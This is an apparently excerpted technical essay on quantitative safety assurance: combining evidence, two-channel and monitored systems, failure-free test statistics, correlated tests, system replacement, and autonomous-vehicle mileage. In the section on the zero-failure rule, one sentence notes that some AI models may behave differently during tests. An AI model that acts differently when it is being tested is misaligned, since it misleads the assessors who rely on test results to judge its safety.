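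In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier examine what happens when a source of evidence may be biased. In one of their examples, a source has a 75% chance of being reliable, and otherwise always gives the same answer. It reports on predictions that come true 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. A positive report on a different prediction then lowers it to 67%, because bias is now a better explanation than two unlikely successes. If the source had instead repeated its report on the original prediction, the probability would have stayed at 79%.

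An earlier analysis by Claveau found such failures only when sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable, but this example shows they can also happen with a source that is probably reliable.

Some results are more favourable to the thesis. In Claveau and Grenier's model, two fully independent sources always give stronger support than one shared source if the predictions they test are otherwise the same, though partial steps towards independence do not always help. Across all the combinations of values they examined, greater variety increased support about three times as often as it failed to, even in the worst case. Claveau and Grenier think this justifies variety as a rule of thumb, although the ratio is not a probability of success in practice, because real cases are not spread evenly over those combinations.

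### Combining confidence across a whole safety case

Littlewood and Wright found no standard way to calculate the confidence in each argument separately and then combine the results, which would be convenient because a safety case may contain many claims. They could easily split their two-legged model into two single-leg models, but could not rebuild it from them, because neither contains all the links between the legs and somebody has to model those links separately.

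The right method also depends on the argument's structure. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes alternative arguments, in which tests and formal verification each support the whole claim, from complementary arguments, in which each premise covers only part of it. For an argument that needs all its subclaims, *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes a cautious rule that the doubt in the main claim is at most the sum of the doubts in the subclaims.

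Adding up the doubts in each claim gives no credit for a second argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that every extra claim with any doubt lowers the total confidence, so a more thorough safety case can appear weaker. It suggests adding a step in which the assessor argues that two sources of evidence rely on mechanisms different enough to justify more confidence together than either does alone. The assessor must still judge how much more confidence is justified.

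*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes building large arguments from standard patterns. In the simplest pattern, one piece of evidence supports one claim, and the assessor states how strongly they would believe the claim if the evidence held, and how strongly if it did not. These patterns can make the calculation more systematic, but an assessor who combines testing with proof still has to estimate how likely the oracle is to be wrong when the specification is wrong.

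## When can the evidence for two redundant channels be multiplied?

Engineers can add a second piece of equipment so that an accident requires two failures. At Sizewell B, either the primary protection system or its hard-wired backup can shut the reactor down. Engineers call such systems channels. If the channels fail independently, their probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) can be multiplied, so two channels with a pfd of one in a thousand each have a combined pfd of one in a million. At 99% confidence, testers could then replace 4.6 million failure-free demands on the whole system with about 4,600 on each channel.

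Multiplying the pfds of two channels can overstate confidence, as multiplying doubts about two arguments can, because the channels may tend to fail on the same demands.

### Demands that are hard for both channels

Two teams that never speak to each other may still mishandle the same difficult combination of readings. Knight and Leveson tested for this in a 1986 experiment with several versions of a program. Burns and Littlewood report in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* that the results comprehensively rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. The experiment also showed considerable benefits, on average, from combining three versions so that only two had to work.

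Littlewood and Miller's 1989 model explains how separately developed programs can fail together. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program from a given development process fails on demand x. This chance is high for difficult demands and low for easy ones. If two teams work separately, the chance that both programs fail on x is θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging over the operational profile gives

P(both fail) = pfdA × pfdB + Cov(θA, θB)

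where each pfd is an average over the programs the team might have written. The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be difficult for both teams.

Suppose 1% of demands are hard. Each channel has a 10% chance of failing on a hard demand and never fails on the others, so each has a pfd of 0.001. Both fail on 1% of the hard demands, so the pair has a pfd of 0.0001. That is a tenth of one channel's pfd but a hundred times the product of the two channels' pfds. If the demands that are hard for one channel were easy for the other, the covariance would be negative and the pair's pfd would be lower than the product.

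Nobody knows the covariance for a real pair of channels. Burns and Littlewood think that estimating the dependence between the channels' failures is essentially as difficult as assessing the whole system as a black box.

### A second channel that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case where multiplication is legitimate. One of them had worked on the assessment of Sizewell B, where the primary system was too complex for anyone to claim it had no faults, but the backup was simple enough that such a claim might have been possible. They therefore described the complex channel, A, by its pfd and the simple channel, B, by its probability F of being fault-free.

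The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it has a fault. So, if we know pfdA and F,

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B has a fault)

= P(A fails | B has a fault) × (1 − F)

= pfdA × (1 − F)

The last step relies on the fact that having a fault is a property of the whole program, which is the same whichever demand comes next. Learning that B has a fault somewhere therefore gives us no information about whether A will fail on the next demand. Learning that B has failed on that particular demand would be informative, because the demand is then probably a hard one. The inequality allows for any overlap between the channels' failures by treating a faulty B as if it failed every time A does.

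If A has a pfd of 0.001 and the probability that B has a fault is 0.01, the system's pfd is at most 0.00001. If 0.01 were B's pfd instead, the system's pfd could be as high as 0.001, because B might fail on every demand on which A fails.

The figure of 0.00001 is an average over two possibilities: a 99% chance that the system never fails, because B is fault-free, and a 1% chance that it may be no better than A alone.

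Littlewood and Rushby point out that "B has a valid proof of correctness" cannot replace "B is fault-free" in the derivation, because the specification may be wrong. The assessor has to allow for that possibility when choosing F.

Burns and Littlewood derive the same bound for continuous operation, with A's failure rate in place of its pfd. They apply it to missed deadlines in control systems. Engineers measure the running time of channel A, which has the full set of features, and calculate in advance the longest possible running time of channel B, which runs only the critical functions. They think such a system could quite reasonably achieve fewer than 10⁻⁷ timing failures per hour. For example, A might miss a deadline once in 10,000 hours, with a one-in-a-thousand probability that the analysis of B is wrong. About five years of running without a missed deadline would support the figure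 for A at 99% confidence, whereas demonstrating 10⁻⁷ directly would take about 5,200 years, and the whole difference comes from the claim about B.

### When both numbers are uncertain

In practice, the assessor knows neither pfdA nor F. The two events are independent given these numbers, but the assessor's beliefs about the numbers may be linked. For instance, if A fails in testing, the assessor may wonder whether the designers misunderstood the plant, and so trust B less too.

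Suppose the assessor thinks there is an even chance that the designers understood the plant well. If they did, A's pfd is 0.0002 and the probability of a fault in B is 0.002. If they did not, the figures are 0.0018 and 0.018. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the products is 0.0000164, which is 64% higher than the product of the averages.

Few assessors could describe such a link in full, so Littlewood and Rushby suggest a cautious shortcut. Let C be the probability of a problem common to both channels, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. If there is one, assume that the system fails on every demand. If C accounts for every link between the assessor's beliefs about the channels, then

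P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pfdA × (1 − F)

where pfdA and F are now the assessor's average values if there is no common problem. Littlewood and Rushby set C at 0.00001, partly because British nuclear guidance recommended that limit for claims about common-cause failures. This doubles the result of the example to about 0.00002.

C soon becomes the main obstacle to a stronger claim. If engineers improve A's pfd to 0.0001 and assessors accept the same figure for the probability of a fault in B, the product falls a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁸, but the system's pfd only halves, to just over 0.00001. Littlewood and Rushby thought this might mean that ultra-high reliability claims deserve scepticism, or that their own shortcut is too crude, since C covers both real common faults and any other link between the assessor's beliefs.

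Burns and Littlewood argue that beliefs about timing failures in the two channels can be independent, because measurement and static analysis share no assumptions. But they assume that the deadlines are correct. If a deadline is too late for safe flight, both channels can meet it and the aircraft will still be in danger, so doubt about the deadlines has to appear elsewhere in the safety case.

*Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives a bound that holds however the beliefs about the two channels are linked. An assessor who is 95% confident that pfdA is below 0.0001, and 90% confident that the probability of a fault in B is below 0.0001, can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. If both claims are true, the system's pfd is below the product of the two limits, and the chance that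 at least one claim is false cannot exceed the sum of the two doubts, 15%.

The 85% is only a confidence level. If the assessor can say nothing else about the remaining 15%, the usable probability of failure on demand (pfd) could be as high as about 0.15.

When both channels are fallible, some assessors choose pessimistic pfds and multiply them, hoping that the pessimism outweighs any dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo formalize this by asking the assessor for a probability that the channels are "not worse than" independent. That probability has to be very high to be useful. With two known pfds of 0.001 and 90% confidence that the channels are no worse than independent, the worst case is a 10% chance that the pair is no better than one channel. The usable pfd is then about 0.0001, a hundred times the product.

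### Updating the probability of a fault

Littlewood and Rushby considered values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for the probability that a simple, carefully verified channel has a fault. They acknowledged that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities.

Even mature methods of analysis call for some caution. Burns and Littlewood describe a method for checking message delays on the CAN bus, a communication link used in cars. Researchers published a proof of the method in 1994, and manufacturers used it to verify systems in at least 20 million cars before others found a flaw in 2007. The flaw could make the results too optimistic, although Burns and Littlewood say it was possible to deduce that it would not cause any missed deadlines.

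Clean operation of B can raise F. Zhao and colleagues intended their 2015 calculation partly for this purpose. Suppose F starts at 0.9 and A's pfd is 0.001, so the bound on the system's pfd is 0.0001. After 10,000 clean demands on B, the bound depends mostly on what the assessor believed about a faulty B beforehand:

| Belief about B's pfd if it has a fault | Probability of a fault after the tests | Bound on the system's pfd |
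|---|---|---|
| An even chance that it is above 0.001, with nothing else stated | 5.3% | 0.00005 |
| The same, with a single-peaked beta curve | 0.7% | 0.000007 |
| Certainly at least 0.001 | 0.0005% | 0.000000005 |

Zhao and colleagues consider the certainty in the bottom row unreasonable, but the top row is far too pessimistic for a two-channel system. Its remaining 5.3% comes almost entirely from faults too rare for any test to reveal, yet the product is calculated as if they made B fail every time A does, which is once in a thousand demands. If B fails only once in a billion demands, the pair cannot fail more often than that. Zhao and colleagues later studied "quasi-perfect" software, which is close enough to perfect for certain practical purposes, and this seems to fit better here.

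The record of earlier products can also be used as evidence for a channel. In the example from their 2018 paper, ten clean products left a 3.5% doubt that the process produces fault-free software at least 90% of the time. If B comes from that process and tests have shown with 99% confidence that A's pfd is below 0.001, Littlewood and Povyakalo's rule gives 95.5% confidence that the system's pfd is below 0.0001. Showing this by testing the whole system would take about 31,000 failure-free demands, compared with 4,603 on A.

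If a fault causes B to fail even once, Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers must replace the entire channel.

### A simple monitor beside a learned component

Many systems have no second channel that could do the whole job. Engineers can instead add a monitor, which watches the main channel and raises an alarm when it detects something unsafe. Other equipment or a person then has to make the system safe. Littlewood and Rushby extend their result to this arrangement:

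rate of undetected dangerous failures ≤ M + λA × (1 − F)

Here λA is the rate at which the main channel fails dangerously, F is the probability that the monitor is fault-free, and M is the rate of failures caused by anything the two share, such as a sensor.

Littlewood and Rushby were writing about aircraft, but the derivation does not depend on how engineers built the main channel, so that channel could be a component trained on data. Evidence about that component would still have to support λA.

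A hypothetical robot arm has a learned controller and a monitor that cuts the power if the arm leaves a marked area or moves too fast. If the controller would cause a dangerous movement once in 1,000 hours and the probability that the monitor has a fault is one in a thousand, multiplying the two gives a rate of one in a million hours. Whether the factory can claim that figure depends on the hazard, the sensors and the complexity of the monitor.

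The monitor has to cover the hazard. A monitor that cuts power when the arm moves too fast or leaves its marked area won't stop the arm from slowly crushing someone's hand inside that area. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the monitored conditions directly from the safety case, because critical software usually meets its detailed requirements and the mistakes are often in the requirements themselves.

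Even a monitor that works as specified may be checking the wrong thing. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. The aircraft had been rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, but a monitor treated any rate that high as implausible, flagged a faulty data connection, and triggered a reset.

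Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the match between a monitored condition and the real hazard is a matter of reliability, not perfection, because it varies from one situation to another. The problem of hard demands therefore applies here too. If the robot's controller and monitor use the same camera, glare could mislead both. Suppose 1% of the controller's dangerous movements happen in glare that also blinds the monitor. Then M is one in 100,000 hours, ten times the product, and further verification of the monitor's code would hardly reduce it. Separate sensors reduce M only if they do not fail under the same conditions.

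The monitor must also be simple enough for a claim that it is free of faults to be credible. A monitor that compares a speed with a limit is simple, but one that has to recognise a person in a camera image would probably contain a learned component. Testers could estimate the monitor's pfd, but the assessor would again have two fallible channels and an unknown covariance. A cheaper sensor that stops the arm whenever anything comes close would be easier to verify but would also stop the arm for a passing trolley.

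### The cost of false alarms

A second channel or monitor adds another way for the system to act when it should not, so Littlewood and Rushby add the harm from false alarms to the harm from missed failures. If an accident is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless stop, a monitor that catches nearly all of the arm's dangerous movements is worth having as long as it causes less than about one needless stop an hour. A false alarm can also be dangerous, as it was on the A300. If it can do as much harm as the failure the monitor is meant to prevent, the monitor has to raise false alarms less often than it prevents failures.

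Suppressing false alarms can make a monitor useless when it is needed. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled fuel transfer, and the one in charge could not send commands to the pumps. An independent device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both control computers had failed.

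Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms, since the control computers had more sensor data. The investigators recommended that the device should always be able to trigger the warning. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. This would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight and seemed unlikely to cause false alarms.

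## When does a past record stop describing future operation?

The 4,603 failure-free demands are good evidence for a pfd below one in a thousand only if future demands will be of the same kind, the test results are independent, the oracle detected every failure, and the system has not changed since. The calculations so far assume that all four conditions hold. If any of them does not, the record may be a poor guide to future operation.

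### What the zero-failure rule takes for granted

The rule uses (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of n demands without failure, where p is the probability of failure on each demand. This p has to be the same in testing and in future use, so the operational profile and the set of failing inputs must stay the same. The formula also assumes that failures on different demands are independent. The rule does not hold for a system that behaves differently during tests, as some AI models may, even if the test demands are perfectly representative.

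The count of failures also has to be right. If each demand fails with probability p and an oracle detects each failure with probability d, a record of n demands looks clean with probability (1 − dp)ⁿ, and testers need 1/d times as many demands to support the same claim. An oracle that misses half of all failures at random doubles the number of demands needed, to about 9,200. Real oracles are more likely to miss one particular kind of failure every time, for instance because the oracle and the program are based on the same misunderstanding of a requirement, and running more tests does not reveal those failures.

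In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) add that there must be no confounding factors, meaning unrecorded influences on the software. They describe a moderately critical program whose developers assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. It did not need location data, and the developers had deliberately avoided any link to GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. A long failure-free record from places with good GPS reception would not have revealed this dependence.

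The program must also start each demand in the same state. Ladkin and Littlewood show that a program with a memory can often meet this condition. For example, a controller that reacts when a temperature rises too fast has to remember earlier readings, but assessors can treat the whole series of readings as one demand. Some reactor protection systems meet the condition in this way, because they respond to a short series of readings and then reset completely.

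### A hundred million failure-free hours

Suppliers often want credit for software that has run for years in other products, which engineers call "proven in use". Assessors told Ladkin and Littlewood that many developers simply wanted to put their operating hours into the formula and read off an integrity level.

In the main example, a client wants to use an existing operating system in a safety function at level 3 of IEC 61508. For a function that runs continuously, this means fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Demonstrating this rate with 99% confidence takes 46 million failure-free hours, and the client has detailed logs of about 100 million.

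An operating system's response to an input can depend on everything that has happened since it started up, so one "demand" is the entire sequence of inputs between start-up and shut-down, including their relative timing. Almost no such sequence occurs twice, and the logs contain only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Those hours support the claim only if the new product will generate sequences with the same probabilities as the old products did, and Ladkin and Littlewood could not see how anybody would demonstrate this.

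Even a restart may not clear all of a system's state. The Linux kernel reportedly leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up and uses the contents to generate random numbers, so some data from the previous run carries over into the next.

They insist that the old and new profiles must be identical, because even a small difference can greatly increase the pfd. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a special combination of inputs, in which it no longer performs its critical function. The supplier's logs would normally leave that mode out. If the special combination arises once in 1,000 demands in the new product, the software will fail at least that often, so this one difference between the profiles adds 0.001 to the pfd.

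The conditions for inferring reliability from failure-free hours are strict, real software rarely meets them exactly, and the formula gives an equally precise answer whether they hold or not. A sceptic could conclude that failure-free hours never justify a numerical reliability claim for software, and that calculating one misuses statistics. That criticism is fair when someone counts hours and checks nothing else.

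The method can still be used. Ladkin and Littlewood write at one point as if the same input sequences had to recur, but the statistics does not require that. A pollster's sample has to come from the same population as the voters, but the people in it need not be the only ones who vote. A reactor protection system that resets after each demand, and is tested on demands drawn from a well-understood profile, can come close to meeting the conditions.

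A past record can also deserve partial credit. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) note in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They find it reasonable to object that this is too harsh. A small change can radically reduce reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, only somewhat less so, though it is hard to work out how much less.

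### Building in doubt about independence

Software failures often come in clusters. The inputs that cause failures may lie close together, so a plant or vehicle that drifts into that region of inputs stays there for a while. One failure can also corrupt the program's memory and cause the next. Successes then cluster too, and a long run without failures may mean only that the tests never reached the inputs that cause failures.

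Salako and Zhao extended conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which takes the worst result that an assessor's partial beliefs allow, to cover this possibility. They describe a system by two numbers: its pfd, x, and the probability λ that a failure is followed immediately by another. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster, which is positive dependence. The chance of n clean tests is

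(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

This reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ when λ = x and to 1 − x when λ = 1. When λ = 1, the first result determines all the others, so a million tests provide no more evidence than one. A system with a pfd just above one in ten thousand would pass 100,000 independent tests with a probability of only about 1 in 22,000, but if the tests were perfectly correlated, that probability would be almost 0.9999.

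Salako and Zhao use perfect correlation to represent some ordinary testing problems. A fault in the test generator may prevent it from ever producing the difficult demands, or the oracle may be unable to recognise a certain failure. In either case, the tests will keep passing however many are run.

### When more clean tests lower confidence

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) applies the model to an assessor who states only a few beliefs. In its first example, the assessor is 75% confident that the pfd is no worse than one in 100,000 and wants to show that it is below one in 10,000. The following table gives the worst-case confidence in that claim, calculated from the paper's formulas. The last two columns use an illustrative 5% prior probability of positive dependence, and in the final column the assessor is instead 75% confident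 that the program is fault-free.

| Clean tests | Certain of independence | 5% chance of positive dependence | The same, if possibly fault-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 40,000 | 99.1% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 9% | 94% |

The values in the second and third columns are similar at first, but after about 40,000 tests the sceptical assessor's confidence starts to fall, even though every test has passed.

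This happens because a long failure-free record is unlikely even for a good system if the tests are independent. Under the worst prior, the assessor's 75% sits at a pfd of exactly one in 100,000. A system with that pfd would fail about five times on average in 500,000 independent tests, and would have only a 0.7% chance of no failures. A slightly inadequate system with perfectly correlated tests would almost certainly produce a clean record. The longer the record, the more it favours this second explanation, whose probability rises from 5% to 91% after 500,000 failure-free tests.

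The same rise and fall occurs with a more realistic prior, one that also gives some probability to much smaller pfds, as a real assessor would. Salako and Zhao found it in their earlier paper, where the assessor specifies a complete smooth curve for the pfd. They proved that with such a curve, any probability of positive dependence, however small, eventually makes the worst-case confidence fall towards zero. A smooth curve gives less and less probability to the ever smaller pfds that could explain an ever longer clean record.

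A prior probability θ that the program is fault-free prevents the collapse, because a fault-free program passes every test, but the doubt still limits confidence. If φ is the prior probability of positive dependence, confidence levels off at about θ/(θ + φ). With θ at 75%, the assessor can reach 99% confidence only if φ is below about 0.8%. If φ is as large as 1 − θ, the assessor's entire doubt about fault-freeness, testing does not raise confidence at all.

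Even a very small doubt about independence can therefore matter. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who has seen 100,000 failure-free tests of a system that cannot be fault-free. An assessor who is certain of independence can be 99% confident that the pfd is below 0.000047. If the assessor gives positive dependence a prior probability of just 0.35%, Salako and Zhao put the limit at 0.1, which is about 2,000 times higher and useless for any critical system.

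Negative dependence, in which failures tend to be followed by successes, makes almost no difference. Testers might cause it by scattering especially difficult demands among easy ones, but a long run without failures soon provides evidence against it.

These are worst cases, and an assessor with good evidence about the test equipment can rule many of them out. For example, a team could give the oracle outputs known to be wrong, or compare the generated demands with plant records. These checks reduce φ, which more testing of the same kind cannot do. Salako and Zhao recommend having enough evidence before the tests begin, because without it even a perfect result may not support the claim.

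### Why a failure can help

A single failure among many successes proves that the tests are not perfectly correlated, because perfectly correlated tests would all have passed or all failed. It also proves that the oracle can detect at least one kind of failure. Salako and Zhao conclude that a record with a few failures can sometimes support a claim better than a record with none.

They illustrate this with a required rate of fewer than one fatal accident in 100 million miles (10⁻⁸ per mile). The developers aim for 10⁻¹⁰, and the assessor is certain that the rate is at least 10⁻¹⁵, because some risk always remains. The next table uses their formulas with an assessor who is 90% confident that the developers reached their goal and gives positive dependence a 5% probability. The failure in the last column comes somewhere in the middle of the record.

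| Miles | Worst-case confidence with no failure | With one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 94% | 0.03% |
| 10 billion | 87% | 3% |
| 100 billion | 0.08% | 77% |
| 1,000 billion | practically 0% | practically 0% |

At any realistic distance, the failure severely weakens the claim. After a billion miles, it reduces confidence from 94% to almost nothing, and restoring even moderate confidence takes about a hundred times as many miles. Under the worst prior, if the developers succeeded, they achieved a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁵. A system that good would hardly ever fail, so the failure is strong evidence that they did not succeed. Further failures raise the required distance again, and consecutive ones raise it more than isolated ones because they suggest clustering.

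Having seen a failure becomes an advantage only at 100 billion miles. By then a clean record is suspicious, since even a system that met the developers' goal would have failed about ten times. The single failure rules out perfect correlation, leaving only weaker forms of clustering as explanations, and the long clean stretches are evidence against those.

The last row does not support Salako and Zhao's statement that confidence can then eventually approach certainty. In a thousand billion miles, a system at the developers' goal would have failed about 100 times. A worse system whose failures come in rare, very long bursts is far more likely to have failed only once. So the recovery in confidence seems to be temporary, at least when the assessor cannot rule out extreme clustering.

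The model also assumes that each result depends only on the one before and that the strength of this dependence never changes. It cannot represent a repair, which is how engineers would normally respond to a failure in a safety-critical system. After a repair, the earlier record describes an older version of the system.

### Why the old version's record is an optimistic prior

A new version often replaces a system that has run well for years. The assessor might naturally use all their beliefs about the old system's pfd as the prior for the new one. This seems cautious if the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as good.

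Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that using the old system's reliability distribution as the prior for the new system is optimistic. In an invented example, the old system is equally likely to be bad, with a pfd of 0.01, or good, with a pfd of 0.0001. The new system is certainly no worse, and it passes 1,000 tests.

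If the assessor gives the new system the old system's prior, the 1,000 failure-free tests practically eliminate the bad possibility, because a pfd of 0.01 would almost certainly have caused a failure. The chance of failure on the next demand is then 0.0001. But the new system could be an improved version of a bad one. If its pfd fell from 0.01 to about 0.0014, it would have a 25% chance of passing all the tests but would still be much worse than the good version. In the worst case, the chance of failure on the next demand is 0.00038, almost four times as high.

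An improvement can turn a fault that testing would have exposed into one that testing will probably miss. "No worse than before" puts an upper limit on the new pfd, but reusing the old prior also involves an assumption about how far below that limit the pfd lies. The two approaches give the same answer before any tests, and reusing the old prior becomes optimistic only after failure-free results are included.

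Littlewood and colleagues also give an example with a smooth prior for the old system and an average pfd of about 0.001. After 100,000 failure-free tests of a new version that is certainly no worse, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is 0.000026. Applying the old system's prior directly to the new version would give 0.000009, about a third of that.

### A conservative treatment of "no worse than before"

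Assessors are seldom certain that a change was an improvement. A repair can introduce a new fault, and a better component can make a system less reliable if the component's specification misrepresents what the system needs. Even so, some regulations rely on claims that a new or changed system is at least as good as an earlier one. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to the one before, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval route for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

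Littlewood and colleagues ask the assessor for a probability c that the new system's pfd is no higher than the old one's. In their worked case, the assessor is 99% confident that the old pfd is at most 0.001, and c is 90%. Both statements are true with a probability of at least 90% − 1% = 89%, and if both are true, the new pfd is at most 0.001 too. The worst case before testing is that the new system has a pfd of exactly 0.001 with 89% probability and otherwise fails every time:

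0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.111

Clean tests of the new version then rule out the worst possibilities, just as they do in CBI for a single system with an initial confidence of 89%:

| Clean tests of the new version | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.0051 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 |

A thousand tests bring the new version almost to the level claimed for the old one, but, as with a single system, no amount of testing takes the new version's figure below 0.001. If the assessor also gives the old system a 50% chance of being fault-free, there is at least a 40% chance that both systems are fault-free. The new version's figure then falls to 0.000037 after 10,000 failure-free tests and keeps falling with further tests.

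The numbers are illustrative. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no one who had put a probability on such a claim in practice, although people often make it informally.

The same mathematics applies when the system stays the same but its environment changes, as when engineers reuse a component in a new product. The belief is then that the new environment is no more demanding than the old one. That belief proved wrong when engineers reused the inertial platform of the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5.

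How far an assessor can trust the claim depends on what changed. Salako and colleagues think it is usually very credible when engineers add an independent safety monitor to an existing system. The new system can fail dangerously only on demands where the old one did, so its pfd cannot be higher, whatever the profile. Deliberately hard tests can support a similar claim. If difficult demands make up 10% of the tests but only 1% of real use, and everything else matches, the pfd should be lower in real use than in the tests, provided the testers have correctly identified which demands are difficult.

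Salako and colleagues also let the two clean records count together. In one of their examples, a company has driven an automated vehicle in one city and wants to use it in another, where it is 95% confident that conditions are no worse. It is 90% confident in each city that the rate of fatal accidents is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, and wants 95% confidence that the rate in the new city is below 10⁻⁸. Without the first city, this would take about 75 million clean miles. Their formula gives the following requirements once the old record counts:

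| Clean miles in the old city | Clean miles needed in the new city |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

At best, the old record reduces the new driving required by more than three-quarters, but a much longer record raises the requirement above what it would be with no old record. The company allows for a 5% chance that the new city is worse but sets no limit on how much worse. A very long clean record suggests that the vehicle is extraordinarily safe in the old city, and in the worst case a vehicle that safe there is unsafe in the new one. To avoid this, the company would need evidence that limits how much less safe the vehicle could be in the new city.

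## What has the combination shown for automated vehicles?

Automated vehicles are difficult to assess because process evidence and failure-free operation are both limited. Their core driving functions rely on machine learning, so engineers cannot verify them as they would conventional software. Fatal accidents are rare even among human drivers, so a fleet has to drive an enormous distance without one before that record is strong evidence of safety.

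In 2016, two researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, calculated that distance. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, took human drivers as the standard. US traffic accidents killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle's fatality rate is no higher, the zero-failure rule requires

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

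without a death. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

Even a good vehicle could easily fail this test. A vehicle exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance. One twice as safe would still have only a 22% chance of finishing without a death, and one ten times as safe would fail about one time in four.

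Once deaths have occurred, the developer has to compare two rates, which takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated the miles needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement over human drivers, again at 95% confidence. They made the same calculations for injuries and crashes:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
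| Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate such a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distance rises to 215 billion miles for showing a 5% improvement in the fatality rate, which would take the same fleet nearly 10,000 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release and also need other methods.

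### Outcomes that a fleet can measure

Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Its successor, Waymo, had passed 20 million on public roads by 2020, according to Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The 2013 human rates give the number of deaths, injuries and crashes to expect from average drivers over the same distances:

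| Miles driven | Expected deaths | Expected reported injuries | Expected reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 0.01 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 20 million | 0.2 | 15 | 38 |
| 100 million | 1.1 | 77 | 190 |
| 1 billion | 11 | 770 | 1,900 |

After 100 million miles, a fleet with half the human injury rate would have about 38 injuries instead of 77, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The same distance is too short to show a lower death rate, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 34% chance of covering it without a death. Even with no deaths, the fleet could claim only, at 95% confidence, a rate below three per 100 million miles, which is nearly three times the human rate.

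Even frequent outcomes are hard to compare fairly. Google's fleet had 11 crashes in its 1.3 million miles, or 846 per 100 million, more than four times the rate of reported crashes among human drivers. But seven of the 11 were too minor to require an official report, and without them the rate falls to 308. Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported, perhaps 60% according to one study that Kalra and Paddock cite. Other researchers found that Google's fleet might have fewer crashes involving only property damage than human drivers do, but they could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths.

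The human benchmark of 1.09 covers all roads and vehicles, including motorcycles, whose fatality rate is about 20 times the average, so a taxi service that operates in one city should be compared with people driving on the same streets. The benchmark also changes over time. In 1994 the US rate was 1.73.

Inferring an automated fleet's fatality rate from its injury rate assumes that its ratio of injuries to deaths is the same as for human drivers, who cause about 70 reported injuries for every death. Under that assumption, a fleet with half the injuries might be expected to have half the deaths. But the ratio may differ, because a computer never drives drunk or tired and may have rare, serious failures that people do not. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as one possible cause of such failures. An assessor who relies on the human ratio is therefore adding a prior belief about how the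 vehicle fails.

### How much a prior belief reduces the mileage

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to the RAND problem. In its example, a company aims to build a vehicle 100 times as safe as human drivers, or about one death in 9 billion miles. Before road testing, the assessor states a confidence θ that the company has reached this goal. The assessor is certain that the death rate is at least 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a tyre or engine can always fail.

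Let ε be the company's goal and p the limit the assessor wants to claim, here the human fatality rate. If nobody has died, the worst prior puts θ at exactly ε and the rest just above p. After n miles, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For 95% confidence, this gives approximately

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues report the results for θ = 10% and θ = 90%, and the same formula gives the others:

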